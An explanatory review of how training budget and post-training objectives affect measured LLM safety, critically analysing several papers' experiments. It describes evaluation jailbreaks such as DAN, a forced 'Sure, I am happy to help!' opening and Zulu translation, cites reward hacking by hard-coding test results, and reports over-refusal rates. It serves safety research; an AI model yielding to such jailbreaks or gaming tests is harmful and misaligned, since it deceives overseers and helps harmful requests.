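# How training budget determines when post-training choices affect safety

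## What is a training budget, and how is safety measured?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests, through a series of shorter training stages. Developers make many choices in post-training, including the loss function, the size of each update and the data. Some of these choices affect how safely the finished model behaves, and the strength of that effect can depend on the training budget, which is the amount of training a run gets.

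The training budget matters because developers usually compare their options in runs much shorter than the one they care about. For example, a team might have two recipes for teaching a model mathematics. It trains one model with each for a few hundred steps, finds that both refuse harmful requests equally often, and picks the recipe with the better maths score for a run fifty times as long. This choice is sound only if the two recipes would also be equally safe after the long run. Such comparisons, called short-run ablations, are common. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations with 7-billion-parameter models before they had a final model. Long runs can also last longer than planned. The final reinforcement-learning runs for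 the open model Olmo 3 Think 32B took about five days, and after the release its developers continued the best run for another 21.

### Basic terms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Write $q$ for the prompt and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the tokens of the response. A model with weights $\theta$ gives each of these tokens some probability, based on the prompt and the tokens before it, and SFT adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

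$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P_\theta(r_i \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

This loss falls as the model gives the tokens of the response higher probabilities. The loss function that training minimises is the training objective.

Preference training uses a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected, instead of a single example answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also contrasts the two responses but keeps the SFT loss on the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether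 the answer to a sum is correct.

All of these methods train in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss and adjusts the weights. The batch size is the number of examples used per step, and the learning rate sets how large the adjustment is. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Many safety experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, so far fewer parameters are trained.

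### Units of budget

Researchers state training budgets in tokens, examples, steps or epochs, and converting between these units requires details that are easy to overlook. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives at budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, with a batch size of two. One of its datasets was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school maths problems in its training set. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained on the same dataset for five epochs, usually with a batch size of 16. The table below puts both papers' budgets on one scale. It assumes a round 200 tokens per example, though the actual number depends on the tokeniser and prompt format.

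| Tokens | Examples | Steps, batch of 2 | Steps, batch of 16 | Epochs of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 125 | 63 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 125 | 0.27 |
| 800,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 0.54 |
| 7,473,000 | 37,365 | 18,683 | 2,335 | 5 |

On this assumption, the longest run of Vennemeyer and colleagues took 2,000 steps and the full run of Vishnubhotla and colleagues took about 2,335, but the second run used more than nine times as many tokens. The first run ended about halfway through a single epoch, before the earliest point at which Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times that of Vennemeyer and colleagues. "Early" and "late" therefore mean different things in the two papers, and comparing their curves by step number would be misleading.

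Counting tokens also has problems, although tokens seem to be the safest common unit. As Lambert explains, SFT normally masks the prompt, so only response tokens contribute to the loss. A budget that includes prompt tokens therefore overstates the training signal, especially for tasks such as multiple choice, where the response may be a single letter. A preference pair contains two responses, so if the count includes both, a DPO run covers fewer distinct prompts than an SFT run with the same number of tokens. Some developers also pack several short examples into one training sequence, which puts more useful tokens into each step.

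A training budget can also be measured in computation, which ranks runs differently again because reinforcement learning has to generate text as well as learn from it. Training OpenAI's InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total arithmetic) in the supervised stage and 60 in the reinforcement-learning stage, according to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026).

All of these units count what goes into a run. One can instead ask how far the run has moved the model, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

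$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a starting model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time, and the trained model does each half the time. The divergence of the trained model from the starting one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction, it is about 0.37. Practitioners call KL a distance even though it depends on direction. Values from two papers are comparable only if both papers computed it in the same direction and on similar prompts.

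There is decent evidence that a model loses more as this distance grows. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave safety training to models of several sizes and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. They used learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ and one or two epochs, each with and without LoRA. Across these settings, the safety reward fell as the KL divergence per token grew, and larger models lost less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar relationship across SFT and reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to KL alone explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. However, they measured the loss of capabilities such as general knowledge and coding, and refusal behaviour may not follow the same curve.

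Distance from the starting model is an awkward measure of budget because a team chooses the number of tokens before a run but learns the KL divergence only during or after it. Some objectives also work by keeping the model close to where it started, so comparing them with plain SFT at equal KL would remove part of the effect under study. It is more sensible to hold tokens or steps equal and report KL beside them as a possible explanation of a difference in safety.

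### Measures of safety

The most common measure in these experiments is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Researchers may send the requests as they are or wrap them in a jailbreak prompt, which is wording meant to get around a refusal. Vennemeyer and colleagues used five jailbreaks, one of which is an instruction to start the response with "Sure, I am happy to help!" A second model, called the judge, classifies each response.

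An ASR depends on the requests, on the number of attempts and on the judge, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how each can spoil a comparison. One published set of "harmful" requests included a plea for tips on using adult dating apps. Attempts matter because some studies count a success if any one of many sampled responses is harmful: a request that succeeds 1% of the time per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts with a probability of 98%. The judge's errors follow a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of them that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, the expected score is

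$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems are equally unsafe, with $\alpha$ = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For one system, the judge catches 76% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured unsafe rates are therefore 46% and 60%.

Judge error matters for the study of budgets because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. The judge's error rates may therefore drift during a run, and the measured ASR could change even if the true rate did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar error in models trained on ARC, a set of science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models began to give one-letter answers to everything. When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters replied to harmful requests with stray letters, the judge,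 Llama Guard 3, marked many of the replies as unsafe, which made a loss of the ability to answer look like a loss of safety.

Some experiments grade harm instead of counting successes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, is the standard reference for safety erosion (a measured loss of safe behaviour during fine-tuning) under benign fine-tuning (training on data with no harmful content). They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 against a rubric and the developers' usage policies. They reported the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses that scored 5. These measures can disagree: if every response went from 1 to 4, the average would quadruple but the harmfulness rate would stay at zero. The average also does not distinguish many slightly worse responses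 from a few terrible ones.

Refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, is a simpler measure. It penalises a model that responds to a dangerous question with a warning and a harmless general explanation, and it rewards indiscriminate refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same responses for compliance (the opposite of refusal) and for harmfulness. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, so some of the answers were safe. For their smallest model, with about a billion parameters, the two measures often moved in opposite directions between the first epoch and the fifth. The choice of requests could also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

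Persona questionnaires measure something further from how people use models. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked their models questions about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and recorded P(match), the probability that a model gives the answer a person with the trait would give. A rise in P(match) is persona drift, a shift in the traits a model endorses when questioned.

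Such answers are doubtful predictors of behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), what models said they would do in a described situation barely correlated with what they did (r = 0.04). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire statements closely to test scenarios, but the statements still predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that the problem lies in the human trait categories of the Big Five, the personality scheme that most of this research uses. However, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested traits derived from models' own behaviour, and self-description and behaviour agreed only for verbosity. Repeating a questionnaire on one model during training may be more informative than comparing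 different models, since a change in the answers shows that maths training has altered something unrelated to maths, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do.

### What a flat comparison can mean

The team's two recipes may have looked equally safe after a short run for any of three reasons. They may be equally safe at every budget. They may already differ, but by less than the measurement error. Or their order may reverse with more training, in which case even a precise early measurement would lead the team to the wrong one. Measurement error has several sources, including the finite set of requests, the randomness in sampled responses and the variation between training runs. Repeating the evaluation reduces some of this error, but only training again with new random seeds shows how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

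Two terms distinguish these cases. The separation point is the smallest budget at which the difference between two choices exceeds the measurement error. A crossover is a budget at which their ranking reverses. The invented numbers below illustrate both terms, assuming that any difference of up to three percentage points could be error.

| Budget (steps) | ASR, recipe A | ASR, recipe B | B minus A |
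|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 9% | +1 |
| 400 | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| 1,600 | 16% | 17% | +1 |
| 6,400 | 27% | 18% | −9 |

*Invented data.*

At 100 steps, the team sees a tie between the two recipes. The separation point is above 100 steps and at most 400, where recipe A is clearly safer. The crossover comes between 1,600 and 6,400 steps, and by the end recipe B is safer by nine points. If the team had stopped at 400 steps, it would have had a statistically solid result but chosen the recipe that is less safe after longer training.

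The recipes tie at both 100 and 1,600 steps, but at 1,600 the curves are about to cross. Telling the two situations apart requires measurements at several budgets. The separation point also depends partly on how precisely safety is measured. If the team used enough requests and repeated runs to reduce the error to half a point, and the one-point gap at 100 steps held up, the separation point would move to 100 steps or below with no change in either recipe. The crossover would stay where it is, but the team could locate it more exactly.

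## Do training objectives differ in safety only after longer training?

Vennemeyer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that objectives differ in safety only after longer training. They fine-tuned models on benign data with six objectives and concluded that the choice of objective hardly matters for safety in short runs but becomes a main factor in long ones. Their curves for one jailbreak show this pattern, but their averages over all jailbreaks and budgets fit it poorly. Two of the six objectives also used unsafe responses in training, which plain SFT did not. The evidence for a late difference is stronger for persona drift than for jailbreak resistance.

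### The six objectives

Plain SFT is the baseline, and $L_{SFT}$ below stands for its loss. Conditional fine-tuning keeps this loss but puts a control token $c$, such as a marker for safe or unsafe text, in front of each prompt:

$$L_{CFT} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln P_\theta(r_i \mid c, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Users of the finished model add the "safe" marker to the prompt. The idea comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which applied it during pretraining. A reward model scored the text, and each sentence or line got a "good" marker if its score reached a threshold and a "bad" marker otherwise (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). The model still learned from the bad text, but with a marker that nobody would later add to a prompt.

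This mechanism needs both kinds of text. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not say which of their examples, if any, had the unsafe marker. If all the examples were benign and had the same marker, their version was SFT with a constant prefix.

Inoculation prompting also keeps the SFT loss, but it rewrites some prompts to explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed it for training data that contain this behaviour. In one of their experiments, the example answers to programming tasks cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test, and the rewritten prompt asked for code that would pass only that test. The trained model cheated less on normal prompts than a model trained without the added request. They hypothesise that the request keeps the model from learning to cheat without being asked.

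Vennemeyer and colleagues used the method on data without such behaviour. They added a request for something undesirable, such as reward hacking or a logical fallacy, to each prompt with probability 0.5. A prompt might therefore ask for a fallacious solution to a maths problem, while the training answer was correct. Such an example arguably teaches the model to ignore a request to misbehave, which is close to what resisting a jailbreak requires.

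DPO uses a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. In the standard form, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{P_\theta(r^+ \mid q)}{P_{ref}(r^+ \mid q)} - \ln \frac{P_\theta(r^- \mid q)}{P_{ref}(r^- \mid q)}\right]\right),$$

where $P_{ref}$ is the frozen starting model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. At the first step the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero for every pair. As the trained model learns to favour the preferred response by more than the starting model did, the loss falls and that pair has less influence on later updates.

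ORPO needs no frozen copy. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to fix a weakness of SFT, which raises the probability of good responses but does nothing to lower that of bad ones. They demonstrated this by training a small model on only the preferred responses in a preference dataset. The probability of the rejected responses rose as well, since both kinds are plausible dialogue. ORPO therefore adds a contrast to the SFT loss. Let $\bar{P}_\theta(r \mid q)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, which stops long responses from scoring lower just because they are long. The odds of a response are $\bar{P}/(1-\bar{P})$, and the loss is

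$$L_{ORPO} = L_{SFT}(r^+) - \lambda \ln \sigma\left(\ln \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(r^+ \mid q)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(r^- \mid q)}\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. Vennemeyer and colleagues set it to 0.05, so most of their ORPO loss was ordinary SFT. The lowest value that Hong and colleagues report for their main models is 0.1, twice as high.

KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

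$$L_{KL} = L_{SFT} + \lambda D_{KL}(P_\theta \parallel P_{ref}).$$

### Errors or shorthand in the equations

The formulas above for DPO, ORPO and KL regularisation are the standard ones, but Vennemeyer and colleagues print a different formula for each. Their DPO loss has no reference model, so the bracketed term is $\ln P_\theta(r^+ \mid q) - \ln P_\theta(r^- \mid q)$. Their ORPO loss uses the same difference in place of the odds ratio, and their KL loss has a minus sign in front of the penalty.

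These changes would matter if the training code followed the equations. Suppose the starting model already gives the preferred response a log-probability 50 higher than the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. In standard DPO, the pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ in the update. Without the reference model, its weight is $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007, which is roughly one seventy-fifth as much. The printed version would therefore give little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It would also lack standard DPO's built-in restraint on moving away from the starting model.

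If ORPO compares two 100-token responses with mean token probabilities of 0.8 for the preferred one and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the contrast term in the standard loss is $-\ln \sigma(\ln 4)$, or about 0.22 before weighting. If the loss instead used the plain difference in log-probability, which is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 47, the contrast term would be almost zero and ORPO would be effectively the same as SFT for any such pair.

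The minus sign in the KL loss is the strangest of the three. Training minimises a loss, so subtracting the divergence would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. The sign probably comes from reinforcement learning, where the goal, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The minus sign correctly penalises divergence there, but it has to become a plus when the penalty is written as part of a loss.

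The equations are most likely careless shorthand, and the code probably used standard implementations. The results do not settle this. The KL-regularised models showed almost no persona drift, as expected if the penalty worked, but they also had the highest average ASR on GSM8K. The coefficient was only 0.001, so if both loss terms are per-token averages, a large divergence of 0.5 would add only 0.0005 to the loss. Such a weak penalty seems unlikely to keep a model's persona stable when plain SFT let it drift.

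### The experiment and its headline results

Vennemeyer and colleagues trained five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B) on four datasets. Two of the datasets, GSM8K and the engineering questions from SuperGPQA (a collection of graduate-level exam questions), have answers that a program can check. For the other two, on cybersecurity and legal reasoning, a separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 100. Every run used LoRA with a rank of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and stopped after a fixed number of tokens.

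They tested safety with harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five jailbreaks. One was the instruction to begin with a cheerful agreement. The others asked the model to play an unrestricted assistant, write a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic, translate the request into Zulu and then respond to it, or act as "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), a character from a well-known prompt who is free of all rules.

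They do not report the number of steps, so the table below gives estimates based on their batch size of 2 and, as before, 200 tokens per example. It also shows what they observed at each stage.

| Tokens | Estimated steps | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–50,000 | 63–125 | ASR similar for all six objectives |
| 200,000–400,000 | 500–1,000 | ASR separates by objective |
| 400,000–800,000 | 1,000–2,000 | Persona drift becomes clear for some objectives |

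The step counts would be lower for datasets with longer answers. At 500 tokens per example, the longest run would take only 800 steps.

The main evidence for the separation comes from curves for Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K and attacked with the DAN prompt. SFT and DPO had the steepest rise in ASR, while ORPO had the lowest ASR at large budgets. Vennemeyer and colleagues report similar patterns for Gemma 2 9B and for legal reasoning. When they plotted all five models together, the results grouped by model at 25,000 tokens and had begun to group by objective by 400,000 tokens. This grouping describes how the plots look and was not tested statistically.

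Greater safety came with lower capability. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, the Llama model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the problems and had an ASR of 9.3%. With ORPO it solved 60.0% and had an ASR of 8.7%. ORPO's accuracy was therefore 13.5 points lower, while its ASR was only 0.6 points lower, a difference in ASR well within the measurement error. On these numbers inoculation prompting is the better choice, and Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend it as a practical default.

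ORPO's accuracy was also low between 25,000 and 100,000 tokens. The paper's explanation is that learning the task and the contrast between responses at once slows the model down. ORPO may also have seen fewer maths problems than SFT did, if both responses in a pair counted towards the budget. This could make ORPO look safer too, since it would have had less of the training that erodes safety. But it cannot fully explain the safety difference, because DPO uses the same kind of pairs and its ASR rose almost as steeply as SFT's.

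At small and medium budgets, most persona drift on the Dark Triad questions was within the confidence intervals. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with the dark traits clearly more often than before, and SFT models drifted most. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no statistically significant drift at any budget. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable for most objectives, so the drift was fairly specific to the dark traits.

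Inoculation prompting thus appeared to limit jailbreaks but not persona drift. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that it works only in contexts that resemble the rewritten prompts, which a persona questionnaire does not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides some independent support. In that study, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including benign ones. The experiment used harmful data, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how it performs with maths problems.

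Wichers and colleagues also report preliminary experiments that cast doubt on whether the benefit grows with the budget. In two of their four settings, inoculation seemed to prevent the unwanted behaviour less well as the number of training steps increased. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the added instruction. On StrongREJECT, models trained with inoculation complied slightly less with harmful requests in two cases, more in another, and about equally in the last.

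### What the averages show

Vennemeyer and colleagues also averaged the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B over all budgets and attacks. The table shows these averages in per cent, with 95% margins, and whether each method trained on unsafe responses.

| Objective | Unsafe responses in training | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Yes, as rejected | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
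| SFT | No | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | Yes, as rejected | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | Not stated | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation | No | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| KL | No | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On three of the four datasets, all six intervals overlap heavily. The methods differ by at most 1.6 points on SuperGPQA, 1.2 on cybersecurity and 0.5 on legal reasoning. Only GSM8K shows differences large enough to take seriously, and the order there only partly fits the headline claim. ORPO is lowest, as claimed, but plain SFT is second lowest, and the three methods meant to structure or restrain learning (conditional fine-tuning, inoculation prompting and KL regularisation) have the highest values.

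Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If their errors are independent, with margins $a$ and $b$, the margin on their difference is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. On GSM8K, SFT exceeds ORPO by 1.7 ± 1.6 points and KL regularisation exceeds SFT by 3.0 ± 2.0, so both differences narrowly exceed their margins. Inoculation prompting exceeds SFT by 1.6 ± 1.8, which could be due to chance. Every model received the same harmful requests, so a paired analysis might be more precise.

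Averaging across budgets and jailbreaks could easily hide a difference that appears only late in training. Suppose there were six budgets, doubling from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, and two objectives differed by six points under one of the five jailbreaks, but only at the two largest budgets. Their averages would differ by 6 × 1/5 × 2/6, or 0.4 points, which is too little to notice. The near-ties on SuperGPQA, legal reasoning and cybersecurity are therefore compatible both with real differences late in training and with none.

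However, if KL regularisation had matched SFT at small budgets and beaten it at large ones under every attack, its average would be lower than SFT's. Its average is three points higher, so the KL-regularised model must have been less safe than the SFT model for some combinations of budget and attack, and by at least three points in at least one of them. The DAN curves may well show KL regularisation ahead of SFT, but then it must do worse on other jailbreaks by enough to outweigh that lead. A team that chose KL regularisation for its resistance to jailbreaks would be relying on the result for one prompt.

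The same reasoning applies to Vennemeyer and colleagues' claim that inoculation prompting always had an ASR equal to or lower than that of SFT on GSM8K. Their average ASR for GSM8K is higher with inoculation prompting than with SFT, although the difference is within the error.

At 800,000 tokens, ORPO's 8.7% is above its average of 6.8%, while inoculation prompting's 9.3% is below its average of 10.1%. If the averages give six budgets equal weight, the other five must average 6.4% for ORPO and 10.3% for inoculation prompting. The gap between the methods would then have narrowed from an average of nearly four points in the shorter runs to 0.6 in the longest, which is the opposite of the headline claim. This calculation assumes that both sets of figures cover the same attacks, which Vennemeyer and colleagues do not state. If the attacks differ, the figures are not comparable.

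### Safety data in the preference pairs

Even a clean separation on GSM8K would not show that the objective caused it. DPO and ORPO need rejected responses, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among them to supply safety information. SFT does not use rejected responses, so their comparison changed the data along with the loss function, although they describe the data as fixed.

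This confound grows with the budget. A run of 800,000 tokens contains 32 times as many preference pairs as a run of 25,000, and so 32 times as many examples of what not to say, while an SFT run contains no unsafe examples at any length. If a few dozen such pairs have little effect and a few thousand have a large one, ORPO would diverge from SFT in safety late in training even if its loss function were no better. Inoculation prompting may have a weaker form of this advantage, since about half of its prompts request bad behaviour and are paired with a good answer.

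Comparing DPO with ORPO is fairer because both received the same kind of pairs, so any difference between them has to come from the objective or its settings. ORPO's average ASR was 2.3 ± 1.6 points lower than DPO's on GSM8K and slightly higher on SuperGPQA, and the two methods were practically tied on the remaining two datasets. This is modest evidence that the objective matters on GSM8K. Unsafe examples were not enough by themselves to make a method safer than SFT, because DPO had them and did no better.

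SFT and KL regularisation are the other pair that can be compared fairly, since neither received unsafe responses. On GSM8K, KL regularisation had a higher ASR and less persona drift than SFT.

The persona result is more convincing because safety data cannot explain it. DPO's training data included unsafe examples, yet the model's persona drifted, while KL regularisation's data included none and the persona did not drift. In both fair comparisons, the objective affected persona drift only at the larger budgets. The result is limited by its reliance on questionnaire answers, which predict behaviour poorly.

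Two more sets of runs would separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. One would add to the SFT data as many refusals of harmful requests as there are unsafe responses in the ORPO pairs. The other would use ORPO with wrong maths answers as the only rejected responses. If ORPO kept its advantage in both, the advantage would be due to the loss function.

An earlier experiment came closer to such a control. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to keep a Qwen3 8B model aligned while training it on a task that would otherwise cause broader misbehaviour, and held the total number of examples equal when comparing DPO with other methods. DPO and KL regularisation gave the best trade-offs between the task and alignment, whereas simply mixing in a small amount of alignment data did not improve general alignment. In the GSM8K curves, DPO was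 one of the worst methods. The tasks differ too much for the results to contradict each other directly, but the contrast suggests that the content of the preference pairs matters at least as much as the choice of objective.

ORPO does not inherently protect safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods at the same LoRA rank and found that ORPO was the most effective at making safe models unsafe, while DPO was the best at restoring safety. ORPO seems to teach efficiently whatever preference its pairs contain.

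### Missing repeats

Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report repeating training runs with different random seeds, so their confidence intervals cover only variation across test items. A margin of ±1.2 points on an SFT model applies to that one trained model, not to SFT as a method. Since the largest difference in the GSM8K averages is under five points and most are under two, variation between runs could explain much of the ranking.

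It is also unclear whether each budget had its own training run or whether the smaller budgets were checkpoints from one long run. Checkpoints would make the curves look more reliable than they are. A run that happened to lose some safety at 200,000 tokens would probably still be less safe at 400,000 and 800,000, so a single chance drop would look like a trend across budgets.

Testing several models and datasets partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, since a fluke in one run should not recur in another. ORPO's rise to the top at large budgets on both Llama and Gemma is therefore some evidence of a real difference. But the only full table covers a single model, and it shows no clear ranking on three datasets. By comparison, Wichers and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least five training runs, and over at least ten in one setting. Repeats would take little compute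 here because the runs are so short.

### Refusal circuits under SFT and ORPO

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined the internals of models trained with some of the same methods. They compared SFT, ORPO and a form of SFT in which the example answers begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. They started with base models, which have had no post-training, and trained them to refuse, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues started with safe models and measured how much safety the models lost.

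The table shows the ASR on StrongREJECT requests, sent directly or with one of six jailbreaks, and the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refused. All values are in per cent.

| Training | ASR: Llama 3.1 8B | ASR: Gemma 2 9B | ASR: Qwen3 8B | Over-refusal: Llama | Over-refusal: Gemma | Over-refusal: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 | 72.1 | 33.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
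| SFT | 34.3 | 31.0 | 7.4 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 42.8 | 0.8 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest ASR on all three models, although its lead over reasoning on Qwen is within the margin of error. It also refused about a third of the harmless questions. SFT refused even more of them and was much easier to jailbreak. The gap between ORPO and SFT is far larger than any gap in the GSM8K experiment.

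The training data differed again. The two SFT methods trained on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO needs pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it 11,179 safety pairs and none of the ordinary instructions. ORPO therefore had nearly three times as many safety examples, although they call the data matched. With three epochs and an effective batch size of 128, ORPO trained for about 262 steps and SFT for about 469. ORPO's much lower ASR after fewer steps may be due more to its data than to its loss.

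To find out where refusal happens, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the internal activity of one component with its activity on a harmless prompt, and measured how far this moved the model from refusing towards complying. If $D$ is the difference between the scores of the likeliest refusal token and the likeliest compliance token, the effect of the component is

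$$\Delta = \frac{D_{patched} - D_{harmful}}{D_{harmless} - D_{harmful}}.$$

A value of 1 means changing this component alone makes the model treat the harmful prompt like the harmless one. A value of 0 means the component has no effect, and a negative value means the component normally works against refusal.

In the Llama model trained with SFT, one attention head near the end of the network (a unit that moves information between tokens) had an effect of −0.33. The effect was weaker after training with reasoning (−0.20) and after ORPO (−0.15). The components that mattered most for refusal also shifted from attention heads towards the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why ORPO is harder to jailbreak. The other models did not show the same pattern. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over many components,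 and in Qwen the feed-forward layers dominated under every method.

They also extracted a refusal direction from each model, which is the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions for SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for reasoning, so adding a contrast term changed the direction less than training on reasoning did. SFT and ORPO behaved so differently under attack that one might have expected a larger internal difference if the objective were responsible. The similarity fits the view that ORPO simply received stronger safety training, but does not prove it.

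Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which is useful to measure because a low ASR may only reflect a general readiness to refuse. Part of the over-refusal in the Gemma model trained with ORPO was easy to correct. When Nguyen and colleagues shifted the model's activations away from the refusal direction, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the ASR on a different set of jailbreaks rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. It is unknown whether ORPO's advantage on GSM8K also involved over-refusal.

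All of these models trained for a fixed budget, so the experiment cannot show when the differences appeared. Small differences also call for caution. When Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the same ORPO-trained Gemma model twice, with the same hardware, software and numerical precision, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, a shift of seven percentage points. These were borderline prompts and the measure was refusal rather than ASR, but the shift is larger than any gap between objectives in the GSM8K averages.

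## Which training settings affect safety from the first steps?

A short run can reduce safety by the same amount under several objectives, so a tie between them doesn't show that the run was harmless. In several experiments on benign data, models lost much of their safety within one epoch, and in one experiment they did so within 25 steps. Of the training settings, the learning rate has the clearest effect. Smaller batches also reduce safety more, and training all the weights can reduce it much sooner than LoRA.

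### Damage within 25 steps

The fastest loss of safety on benign data comes from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. Five epochs with a batch size of 20, or 25 steps, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2% to 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, or 1,250 steps, the ASR reached 71.2%, so fifty times as much training did no further damage. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6% with 100 examples and to 57.9% with 5,000.

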